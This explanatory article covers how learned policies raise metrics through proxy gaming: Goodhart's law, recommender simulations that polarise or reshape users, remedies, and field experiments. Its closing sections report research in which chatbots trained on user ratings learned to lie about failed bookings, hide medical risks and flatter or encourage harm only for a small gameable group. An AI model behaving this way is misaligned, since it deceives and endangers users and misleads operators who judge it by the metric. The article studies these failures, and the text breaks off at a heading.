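# Learned policies that raise a metric by targeting users instead of improving the service

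## How a targeting policy can raise a metric without improving the service

Many online services use software to decide whom to contact and what to offer them. A shop's system picks which customers get a voucher, and a language app picks what hour to remind each learner. The learned rule behind these choices is called a policy. It selects an action for each person based on the data the system has about them. An outreach policy selects whom to contact, when, through which channel and with what message.

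A metric is the number that a policy's operator uses to judge it, such as the share of users who give a thumbs-up or the days per month on which they open the app. It is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether the service helped anyone. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) give everyday examples in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. A platform that wants to know what people like measures what they click, and an education authority that wants to know who teaches well measures pupils' test scores. The measured population is the people whose behaviour or answers enter the metric, and it may be much smaller than the population the service is for.

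Designers often use the metric to train the system too. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and repeats those that brought more reward, the signal its designers set it to increase. If the reward is a thumbs-up, training favours whatever brings in more of them. The system can do this by helping people, but it can also do it by proxy gaming, in which the metric rises because of a change in who is counted, how they respond or what the operator credits to the system, while the quality of the service stays the same.

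### The metric as an average over the people it counts

Most of the metrics in question are averages, and a short formula covers them:

M = (Σ wᵢyᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the recorded response of person i, for instance 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "dissatisfied". The weight wᵢ is 1 if person i is counted and 0 if not. The numerator adds up the good responses among the people counted, and the denominator is the number of people counted. The formula reflects whether the service helped person i only to the extent that yᵢ does.

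Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are satisfied. If a survey reaches every user and they all answer truthfully, it gives a satisfaction rate of 60%. If the service then solves the problems of 100 dissatisfied users, the same survey gives 70%. This is the intended way to raise the metric, because the responses change as a result of more users benefiting from the service.

Changing who is counted can raise the metric more, without benefiting anyone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and the operator surveys only 500 people, of whom 450 are satisfied. The result is 90% instead of the true 60%, because the survey leaves out 350 dissatisfied users. If people answer truthfully, M exceeds the true average by the covariance between w and y, divided by the average of w. The covariance measures how much more often users are both surveyed and satisfied than they would be by chance.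 Here 45% of all users are both, compared with 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, by chance. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by the surveyed share of 0.5 gives 0.30, which is the 30-point gap between the survey result and the true average.

Commercial metrics can have this property even when they don't involve a survey. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and judged each new version by two figures. "Engagement breadth" is the share of days on which each user engaged, averaged over all users in a test group. "Engagement depth" is the group's total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all, so a user's behaviour determines whether they are counted. If five users spend 60 minutes a week with a character and five spend 10, depth is 35 minutes. If a new version drives away the five occasional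 users, total use falls from 350 minutes to 300, but depth rises to 60. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both figures, as Meta's team did. Seven of its eight deployed versions raised both, so departing users probably don't explain those gains.

A policy can't raise a metric this way if the denominator is fixed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a trial with about 6,700 users in each group. Its next-day retention is the fraction of all users assigned to a group who come back the next day, so someone who leaves for good stays in the denominator and lowers the figure. The same trial has a subtler version of the problem, because weights need not be 0 or 1. Long sessions dominate its per-session behaviour rates unless the analyst truncates them. The new policy shortened sessions by 19%, so it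 changed the weights and possibly the behaviour too.

A policy can also change the answers users give without changing who is counted. If it gets 100 of the 400 dissatisfied users to tick "satisfied", by flattering them or by asking when they are in a good mood, the full survey gives 70%. Really helping 100 people produced the same figure, so M cannot distinguish the two cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of proxy scores. It argues that a score compresses many qualities into one number, so different behaviours can get the same score, and training then does not favour the honest one.

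An example without a learning system comes from English hospitals, which in the 2000s had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on an earlier case study, report that some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances and put stretchers in hallways so they would count as "beds". Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Faulty memory may explain part of that 21-point gap, but probably not all of it.

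Both kinds of distortion have counterparts in research on recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes a change in who uses the service from a change in what a given user is interested in.

A policy can also get credit for outcomes that would have happened anyway, and in this case M itself may be perfectly accurate. Suppose the operator messages 200 people who were all going to return that week regardless. A dashboard that credits every return after a message to the message will show 200 attributed outcomes. But the quantity that matters, the caused effect, is zero, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the messages.

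Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message, so the operator needs a comparison. A holdout group is a set of people, chosen at random, to whom the operator does not apply the policy. If the operator withholds the message from a random 100 of the 200, all 100 still come back. The return rate is 100% in both groups, so the comparison shows no effect from the message. The choice must be random because the policy passes people over for a reason, perhaps that they seem unlikely to return, and those people would make a poor comparison. In practice, return rates are lower and noisier, and detecting a small effect takes a large holdout group.

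A holdout group helps avoid crediting a policy with outcomes that would have happened anyway, but it protects against little else. If a policy coaxes people into giving good ratings, a randomised trial will correctly find that the policy caused more good ratings, whether or not the service improved. Random assignment also does not fix a metric like engagement depth, which is averaged only over people who engage. The two groups start out alike, but the people who engage in one may differ from those who engage in the other.

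### Goodhart's law and the schools of Chicago

The general pattern is much older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where central banks had targeted measures with a stable relation to inflation, and in most cases that relation then broke down. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities.

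Schools offer perhaps the closest parallel to a targeting policy. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms, one by the district in 1996 and one under the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002, that held schools to account by the number of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. A school judged by its number of passes has a reason to concentrate on pupils just below the standard. A few extra lessons for a pupil five points short may add one pass, while a year of work with a pupil forty points short may add none. The pupils in the middle did score better, so this was not pure gaming, but the rising pass rate did not show that the weakest pupils had made no gains.

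*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The mildest, the "regressional" variant, needs only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which yields tall players who are not quite the best. In the "extremal" variant, hard optimisation leads into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the "causal" variant, proxy and goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. Surveying only contented users is an example. In the "adversarial" variant, someone deliberately works against the measure.

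The harm from optimizing a proxy metric depends on how large the metric's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the metric as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare, only a weak form of the law holds. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, and the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Most of the highest scores then come from enormous errors, so selecting them serves the goal less well than selecting less strictly. The model is very simple, but it gives a reason to worry more about a metric that a few unusual cases can dominate.

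### Why learned policies find these routes

Personal data matters because the shortcuts depend on telling people apart. An operator who surveys 500 of the 1,000 users at random will get about 60% again. To reach 90%, the policy needs data that indicates who is content, such as purchases, complaints and past ratings. The same data shows who returns every day, and any message sent to those users will look effective. It can also show who is easy to sway. In simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), chatbots learned during training to identify the 2% of users whose approval they could win through harmful behavior, and they behaved properly with the rest.

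Repeated training can teach a policy to target users without anyone intending it. Suppose a system tries sending its survey at different moments, and one falls just after a successful delivery. Scores at that moment are higher, so the next round of training uses it more. The survey then leaves out customers whose parcels went missing, although no engineer chose to exclude them. Improving deliveries would also have raised the score, but that takes vans and drivers, while the policy already controls the survey's timing. Manheim and Garrabrant say the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at the proxy, and they expect AI to make these effects worse.

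Training can push a policy past the point where its proxy is accurate, as it did with one version of Meta's chatbots. The team trained each version partly against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. For the twelfth version, the reward model rated the new responses above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in 43.7% on internal test conversations. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65% on user conversations. In the live test, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and from then on they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. The live test revealed the failure because engagement depth fell. But engagement is also a proxy, and if it had risen, there would have been no other metric to reveal the failure.

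Intent is a poor test of whether a policy has gamed a metric, because gaming doesn't require a system that wants to deceive anybody. Krueger and colleagues define an incentive without reference to motives, as present to the extent that a behaviour would raise measured performance. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews the literature on reward hacking and finds agreement that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. Deliberate manipulation is a separate possibility, and views of it have had to change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set it aside on the ground that the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that later models might not be. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained two years later were small, yet they arrived at targeted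 manipulation through random variation and selection.

### When targeting is legitimate

Targeting users does not by itself mean that a policy is gaming the metric. Suppose the service with 1,000 users can make 100 support calls. If it chose users at random, about 60 of the calls would go to people who are already satisfied. A policy that instead calls 100 dissatisfied users whose problem a call can solve raises the survey result from 60% to 70%, and the whole increase comes from solving those problems. This policy uses the same personal data and much the same prediction methods as one that games the survey. Targeting is legitimate when it sends help to the people it benefits most, which means ranking users by the causal effect a call would have on them. Ranking them by how likely they are to be satisfied after a call would favour people who never needed one.

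Analysts can't observe a change's effect on an individual, so they use randomised trials to estimate its average effect on people with similar characteristics. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) does this for changes to a recommender system. One trial, with about 9.4 million users in the treatment group and 10.5 million in the control group, gave newer titles more weight in training. Even with that many users, the raw estimates for 100 types of user were very noisy, and a pattern appeared only after smoothing. The change worked better for users who were highly engaged and had joined more recently. A second trial, which added data about newly launching titles, found larger effects among less engaged users who had joined earlier. Who benefits evidently depends on the change, and an operator who used the first trial's pattern to target the second change would have chosen the wrong people.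 In both trials, the targeted policy raised engagement significantly more than treating everyone or no one.

Both trials still used engagement as the outcome. Google once similarly took longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, later argued that this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that the rest of the media was lying kept watching.

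## Simulated recommenders that change their own audience

Chaslot's complaint is hard to check on a live platform, because nobody can see what the same viewers would have wanted if the system had shown them something else. Much of the research therefore uses simulated users, whose interests the researcher can measure directly at any time.

Krueger and colleagues consider a news recommender that its operator judges by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by learning more about its readers or by making them easier to predict. They call a change that a system causes in its own incoming data "auto-induced distributional shift". For example, inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. People who have already seen a false story are also more inclined to believe it, and so perhaps to click on similar ones. In the formula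 for M, the weights wᵢ change when moderate readers leave, and the responses yᵢ change when readers' interests change.

Such a shift may be harmless, or even what a system is for. A working collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts, which changes the data it later receives. The news recommender is different because its operator wanted better predictions about the existing readers.

### How a change of training can reveal an incentive

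An incentive can exist without the learner ever acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour it rewards more often than chance, and "hidden" if it would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way.

If some types of reader are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive from the start to drive away the difficult ones. But a recommender that learns only from whether its last prediction was right can't learn to do this, because a reader's departure affects later predictions. Switching to a training method that compares results over a longer period may reveal the incentive, although the metric stays the same. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive people off.

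A very small prediction problem serves as a "unit test" of which training methods reveal such incentives. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. However, if the learner's guess for one of the numbers exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now but removes the other number's entire variance from the next step. If both variances are 1, always guessing zero gives an average loss of 2 per step, while repeatedly guessing just above 0.5 for one number gives about 1.25. A learner that does the latter fails the test, since it makes a worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

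Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses after each error, almost never failed. Population-based training often did. It trains many learners in parallel and, every few steps, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 has a low error by the time the learners are compared, so the method copies it. None of the learners plans ahead, but the comparison comes late enough to include the effects of their earlier guesses. Failures were more common when copying was more frequent and when populations were larger, since a large population is more likely to contain an outlier. A company that tries several versions of its recommender and keeps whichever has the best figures after a month applies similar selection, even if each version only predicts the next click.

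In a second unit test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but having cooperated at the previous step is worth a full point. An agent trained to care only about immediate reward should therefore defect. Population-based training again produced agents that cooperated with their future selves. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also did so in 10 of 30 runs, without any copying. Its agents mostly repeated their last move, so they were usually cooperating when they received the benefit of earlier cooperation, and the estimates credited that benefit to the current move. These runs needed a hand-picked starting point, and without it the agent always learned to defect, but they still show that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

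Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner guesses above 0.5, a competitor then gets the easy next step, and the learner scores worse in the comparison. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where agents in the game still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

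### The news simulation

The same team then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a loyalty score, which determines how often such readers turn up, and a set of interests, which determines what they click. At each step a reader arrives and the recommender chooses the type of article for the top position. Two rules then update the reader's type:

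loyalty ← loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

interest in the top article ← that interest + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the interests to a fixed overall size, so readers gradually care more about what they see at the top and less about everything else.

Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, each on its own copy of the site. In half of the experiments, population-based training copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the user base and the readers' interests changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

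More accurate recommenders tend to shift their readers more anyway, so learners should be compared at equal accuracy. Learners under population-based training caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can find the incentive. The results held under other settings as long as the site started with a roughly even mix of readers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

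Adding context swapping to population-based training had no clear effect on how fast or how far the readers changed. This is probably because the twenty copies of the site develop different mixes of readers, so a recommender that moves between them needs different predictions in each. The unit tests did not have this problem because the right answer was the same in every copy.

### User tampering

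The recommenders in the news simulation only predicted the next click, and longer-term effects mattered only through the selection among them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations. Such a system is meant to account for the later effects of its choices, including changes in the user's opinions. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates those opinions to raise long-term engagement.

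The analysis uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which nodes stand for the system's decisions, features of the world and rewards, and arrows show what influences what. The diagram needs a node for the user's opinions, even though the system can't observe them. For example, two students with new accounts, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on a later article about federal politics. Hidden opinions therefore influence clicks. Recommendations may also influence opinions, in which case the diagram contains a path from a recommendation through the user's opinions to later clicks, and then to reward.

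Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can influence opinions and would gain from doing so. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The second condition is much stricter, and in practice one can only check it in a simulation.

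One test used a Q-learning agent that made 30 recommendations in a row to each of five simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1. Whenever a partisan user received an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied their probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the resulting probability capped at 0.75. This rule simplifies a field finding that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

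An agent might use this because later clicks can make up for an immediate loss. If the factor is 1.1, showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.44, so eight of those articles make up the loss. The switch therefore increases total expected clicks early in a series of 30, but not near the end. An agent that considered only the next click would never do it.

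Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained agent 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the series on left-wing and centrist articles. This let it identify the type of user, much as the chatbots learned to single out gameable users. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, although the users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the polarisation rule did not affect, mostly got centrist articles throughout. The agent behaved similarly with four users who had not appeared in training.

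The agent gained surprisingly little from polarising users. A crude rule that recommended articles at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy even though another would have done about as well. But the crude rule also polarises partisan users by accident, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side, and it benefits from doing so. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much a recommender would lose by never polarising anyone.

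### Penalising changes in preference

One response is to estimate how a new policy would change users before deploying it, and then train the policy to avoid changes that look suspicious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The method requires a standard for which changes are suspicious.

They use three measures to score the items that users choose while the policy is running. The usual measure values each item by the user's preferences at that moment, which the policy may have induced. A policy that completely overwrote people's tastes would score very well on this measure if they enjoyed the result. The second measure uses the preferences the user had at the beginning. The third uses "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would have developed by that time with a recommender that picked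 items at random.

Each test user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a policy could increase engagement by moving preferences there. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated interactions. "Short-sighted" policies maximise the score at the next step, and "long-term" ones use reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction.

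| Policy | Induced preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term policy has the highest engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted policy moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalised long-term policy did much better on the initial and natural measures, as expected, since it was trained on the sum of all three scores. The loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, and it is only about 8% relative to the unpenalised short-sighted policy, but a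 company that already had the unpenalised long-term policy might not consider a 30% loss slight.

Neither of the added standards is neutral. Someone who takes up politics of their own accord will look manipulated when compared with their initial preferences, and a system that followed this standard strictly would keep serving people what they liked years ago. The natural standard allows for change, but it assumes that a random feed doesn't influence people. In the simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, towards the region opposite the one the trained policies favoured. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare with a user who could survey all content and choose freely, but no such user exists, so they use the random feed. Adding the scores together hedges between imperfect standards, and weighting them equally is a judgement call.

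A real operator also can't observe preferences and has to infer them from clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from 7,500 simulated histories, given a known rule for how preferences produce choices. For the unpenalised long-term policy, the model estimated a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true value was −0.08, and 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised policy higher, but an operator relying on its estimates would have thought the unpenalised policy far more benign than it was.

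### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that doesn't require the designer to say which preferences are good. The method gives a system credit only for effects that reach the reward by acceptable routes. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. An action can still change people's interests, but the system gets no reward through that change.

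For example, suppose an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short path. It also has no incentive to keep the person in place, unlike an agent penalized for every departure from the initial state.

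Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to the news simulation by marking the readers' interests as delicate. When comparing recommenders, population-based training scored them as if interests had stayed at their starting values, developed under random recommendations, or followed a simple assumed trend. All three versions reduced the drift in interests, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The rerun also explains more fully why context swapping failed. Swapping slowed learning at first, which kept the drift small, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and they then shifted interests more.

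Some drift remained under every method, even with a completely random recommender, because simulated readers always grow fonder of what they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit it is hard to prove. They also left loyalty out of the delicate part, reasoning that a good service may fairly build it, so the user base changed about as fast as before. A recommender with this objective could still raise its accuracy by losing the readers it predicts badly, unless the designer marked loyalty as delicate too.

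An operator also can't find the right scores through experiments alone, because experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. The method needs a simulator or further assumptions about how people change, and the penalty approach has much the same requirement.

### What happens with real users

One objection to these studies is that the researchers built users who could be changed. Krueger and colleagues say that shift occurs in their news simulation "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule into their users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate would lead to manipulation. The simulations are good evidence that certain training methods find such a weakness in users if it exists, but they don't show whether real people have it, or how strongly.

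The largest experiment on the question suggests that people's tastes are fairly stable, at least over a month. Kalra (2025), *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied an Indian short-video platform with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for 2 million users chosen at random, while 6 million others kept the usual ranking. This feed is close to the random recommender that Carroll's team used to define natural preferences. Users who received it spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which were mainly hateful posts about minorities.

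Users' behaviour changed less than their feeds. When users with the random feed saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than users with the ordinary feed. In a model fitted to the data, a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduced toxic sharing by only 0.16%. Users who had previously seen little toxic content saw more of it with the random feed, but did not share more. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out a difference as small as five percentage points. Kalra concludes that existing tastes largely determine what people do online, and notes that earlier experiments with Meta during a US election also failed to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

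That result is evidence, though not decisive, that real users are less pliable than the simulated ones. The experiment removed personalisation for people who had already been using the platform. If the feed had helped form their tastes over the preceding years, those tastes could easily survive a month of random posts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how quickly one can undo a recommender's influence than of whether it had any.

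The evidence for changes in the user base is stronger. The users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment reduced their viewing the most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other platforms. So the ranking method affected who remained active, much as in the news simulation. The random feed would have made TipTop's remaining audience look less interested in toxic content even if nobody's interests had changed.

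*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign on a short-video platform in China with over 400 million daily users. Celebrities recorded short clips urging people to go to bed, and for about a week the platform gave these clips a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

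Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. Because it rarely offered them any, it collected few signals that they might like it. When the campaign showed them some, they responded, and the system went on to recommend more entertainment of the same kind. In this account, the recommender detected an existing taste rather than creating one. The shift in the feed towards related categories fits the account, but someone who acquired the taste during the campaign might leave similar records. If the clips account for the whole effect, it was also strikingly large for the people they reached. About 18% of treated users received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group, so the extra viewers' use must have risen by about six times the average increase, measured in hours.

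Neither experiment shows a recommender that learned to change people as a strategy. People who wanted less late-night use planned the sleep campaign, and the recommender updated itself on the results. According to Luo and colleagues, it ranks videos by how long a user will probably watch each one and whether they will like or share it. Such a system can change its audience without ever choosing a video for that purpose. Kalra's comparison measures the total effect of personalisation. A strategy of changing users could account for part of that effect, but the experiment can't isolate it. Older studies of deployed systems, which Krueger and colleagues review, have a similar limit. One found that a recommender offered its users a narrower range of items over time, which could happen with or without an incentive to narrow their tastes.

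The simulations suggest that an auditor might check a platform's logs for a system that repeatedly shows a certain kind of user items with low predicted engagement, then gains engagement when what those users click on changes. The learner in the unit test similarly accepted a worse prediction to make the next one easier, and the Q-learning agent showed left-wing users right-wing articles that they would probably ignore. The auditor would have to interpret this pattern carefully, because recommenders also show unpromising items to keep learning what users like. TipTop's ordinary feed, for example, includes a small share of random posts for this purpose.

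## Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users

A chatbot writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to win a good rating than a recommender, which can only choose among existing items. These include telling people what they want to hear. In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users to see which of these ways the training would favour.

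Companies usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators. Users' ratings cost nothing to collect, and users may use the product more if it pleases them. But users rate a reply before they know whether it was true or how following it will turn out. Some also prefer replies that confirm what they already think. Williams and colleagues call the exploitation of such ratings "feedback gaming". It differs from user tampering, where a system gains by changing people's opinions, because the chatbot mostly exploits how people already respond.

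### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. Before the experiment, it behaved well in nearly all test conversations. Each round of training began with thousands of conversations between the chatbot and simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 openings for these conversations, so the researchers never had to repeat one within a run.

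A second language model then rates each reply as the user would. In most settings this rater is another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with instructions that describe the user and ask for a score from 1 to 10. The researchers average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the rater assigns to it. If the rater assigns 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 6, the reply scores 7.1. When a conversation contains two replies, the researchers average their scores.

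Next, the researchers turn these scores into binary ratings. They give the top sixteenth of the conversations a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down, and discard the rest. They simulate a rating button in this indirect way because the rating models were very bad at following instructions to give a thumbs up or down only occasionally.

In the last step of each round, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) updates the chatbot, making the replies in thumbs-up conversations more probable and those in thumbs-down conversations less probable. Many other methods need pairs of replies to the same message, with a judgement about which is better. KTO needs only some good replies and some bad ones, which a rating button can provide. The updated chatbot starts the next round, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising. The final evaluation uses the version with the highest ratings,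 since a company would probably choose that one.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that this loop, which relies on random variation in the chatbot's replies, could overcome the safety training within a few rounds. They also tried a simpler method that only imitates the best conversations, and it led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. This supports their view that the ratings cause the problem, rather than KTO.

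### What the chatbots learned in four settings

In the first set of runs, every user was gameable. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, judged how harmful most of the resulting conversations were.

The therapy talk setting covers twelve problems, such as gambling, drinking, anger and theft. The chatbot sees a message from the user, along with notes like those it might have kept from earlier conversations, and replies once. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy and replacing it once she wins. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and advises her on how to hide it.

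In the booking setting, a user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. The chatbot tries to use a booking tool, which always returns an error. Users can't see the error, and they tend to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions it. The trained chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the user's plans, or asked for more details as though it had not yet tried to book anything. A user who believes in a false booking will eventually find out, but only after giving the chatbot a thumbs up.

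The third setting involves people who are unsure whether to do something harmful. For example, a transplant patient asks about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection medicine. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses this estimate to decide what happens. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which tends to raise their rating of the next reply. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. Of the four settings, this comes closest to user tampering, because the first reply improves a later rating by changing what the user does.

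In the fourth setting, liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users ask political questions, and the chatbot has to infer each user's views from the question. It already agreed with users a good deal before training. After training, it agreed even with the most extreme users, including one who asked whether politics sometimes requires violence.

Customers can't see when a booking has failed, so the same lie can fool any of them. But in therapy talk, many real users would probably rate an honest reply higher than one that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore used this setting to test what happens when only some users are gameable.

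### When only 2% of users are gameable

The researchers created two kinds of therapy user by giving the rater different instructions. In conversations about overspending, for instance, a gameable user wants the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while an ordinary user wants it to tell them not to. The notes the chatbot sees also differ, describing gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and ordinary users as independent.

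Williams and colleagues report that when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot behaved harmfully with them almost as much as in runs with a larger share of gameable users. It behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

The team illustrated the difference with two versions of a chef called Mateo, who has shouted at his sous-chef and then snapped at his wife. Both versions send the same messages, and only the character traits in the notes differ. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance. The same model gave both replies, after training with simulated users, 2% of whom were gameable.

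An invented example shows why such targeting increases approvals. Suppose a chatbot has 980 ordinary users and 20 gameable ones. Ordinary users approve of candid answers 70% of the time and flattery 50% of the time. Gameable users approve of candid answers 30% of the time and flattery 95% of the time. The table gives the expected number of approvals if each user rates one answer.

| Policy | From 980 ordinary users | From 20 gameable users | Approval rate |
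|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for all | 686 | 6 | 69.2% |
| Flattery for all | 490 | 19 | 50.9% |
| Flattery for the 20 alone | 686 | 19 | 70.5% |

Flattering everyone would sharply lower the approval rate, so a chatbot that couldn't tell its users apart would score highest by being candid. If it can tell them apart, it gains 13 approvals by flattering only the 20. An operator would see the approval rate rise by 1.3 percentage points and might well mistake this for a small improvement in the service.

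The gain is small on average, but within the gameable group flattery raises approval by 65 points, which is a strong signal to learn from. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share of the data. They note that a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. If they are right, a large user base offers little protection. A service that trains on a million rated conversations would have 20,000 examples from a 2% group and 1,000 from a 0.1% group.

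### How the chatbot tells users apart

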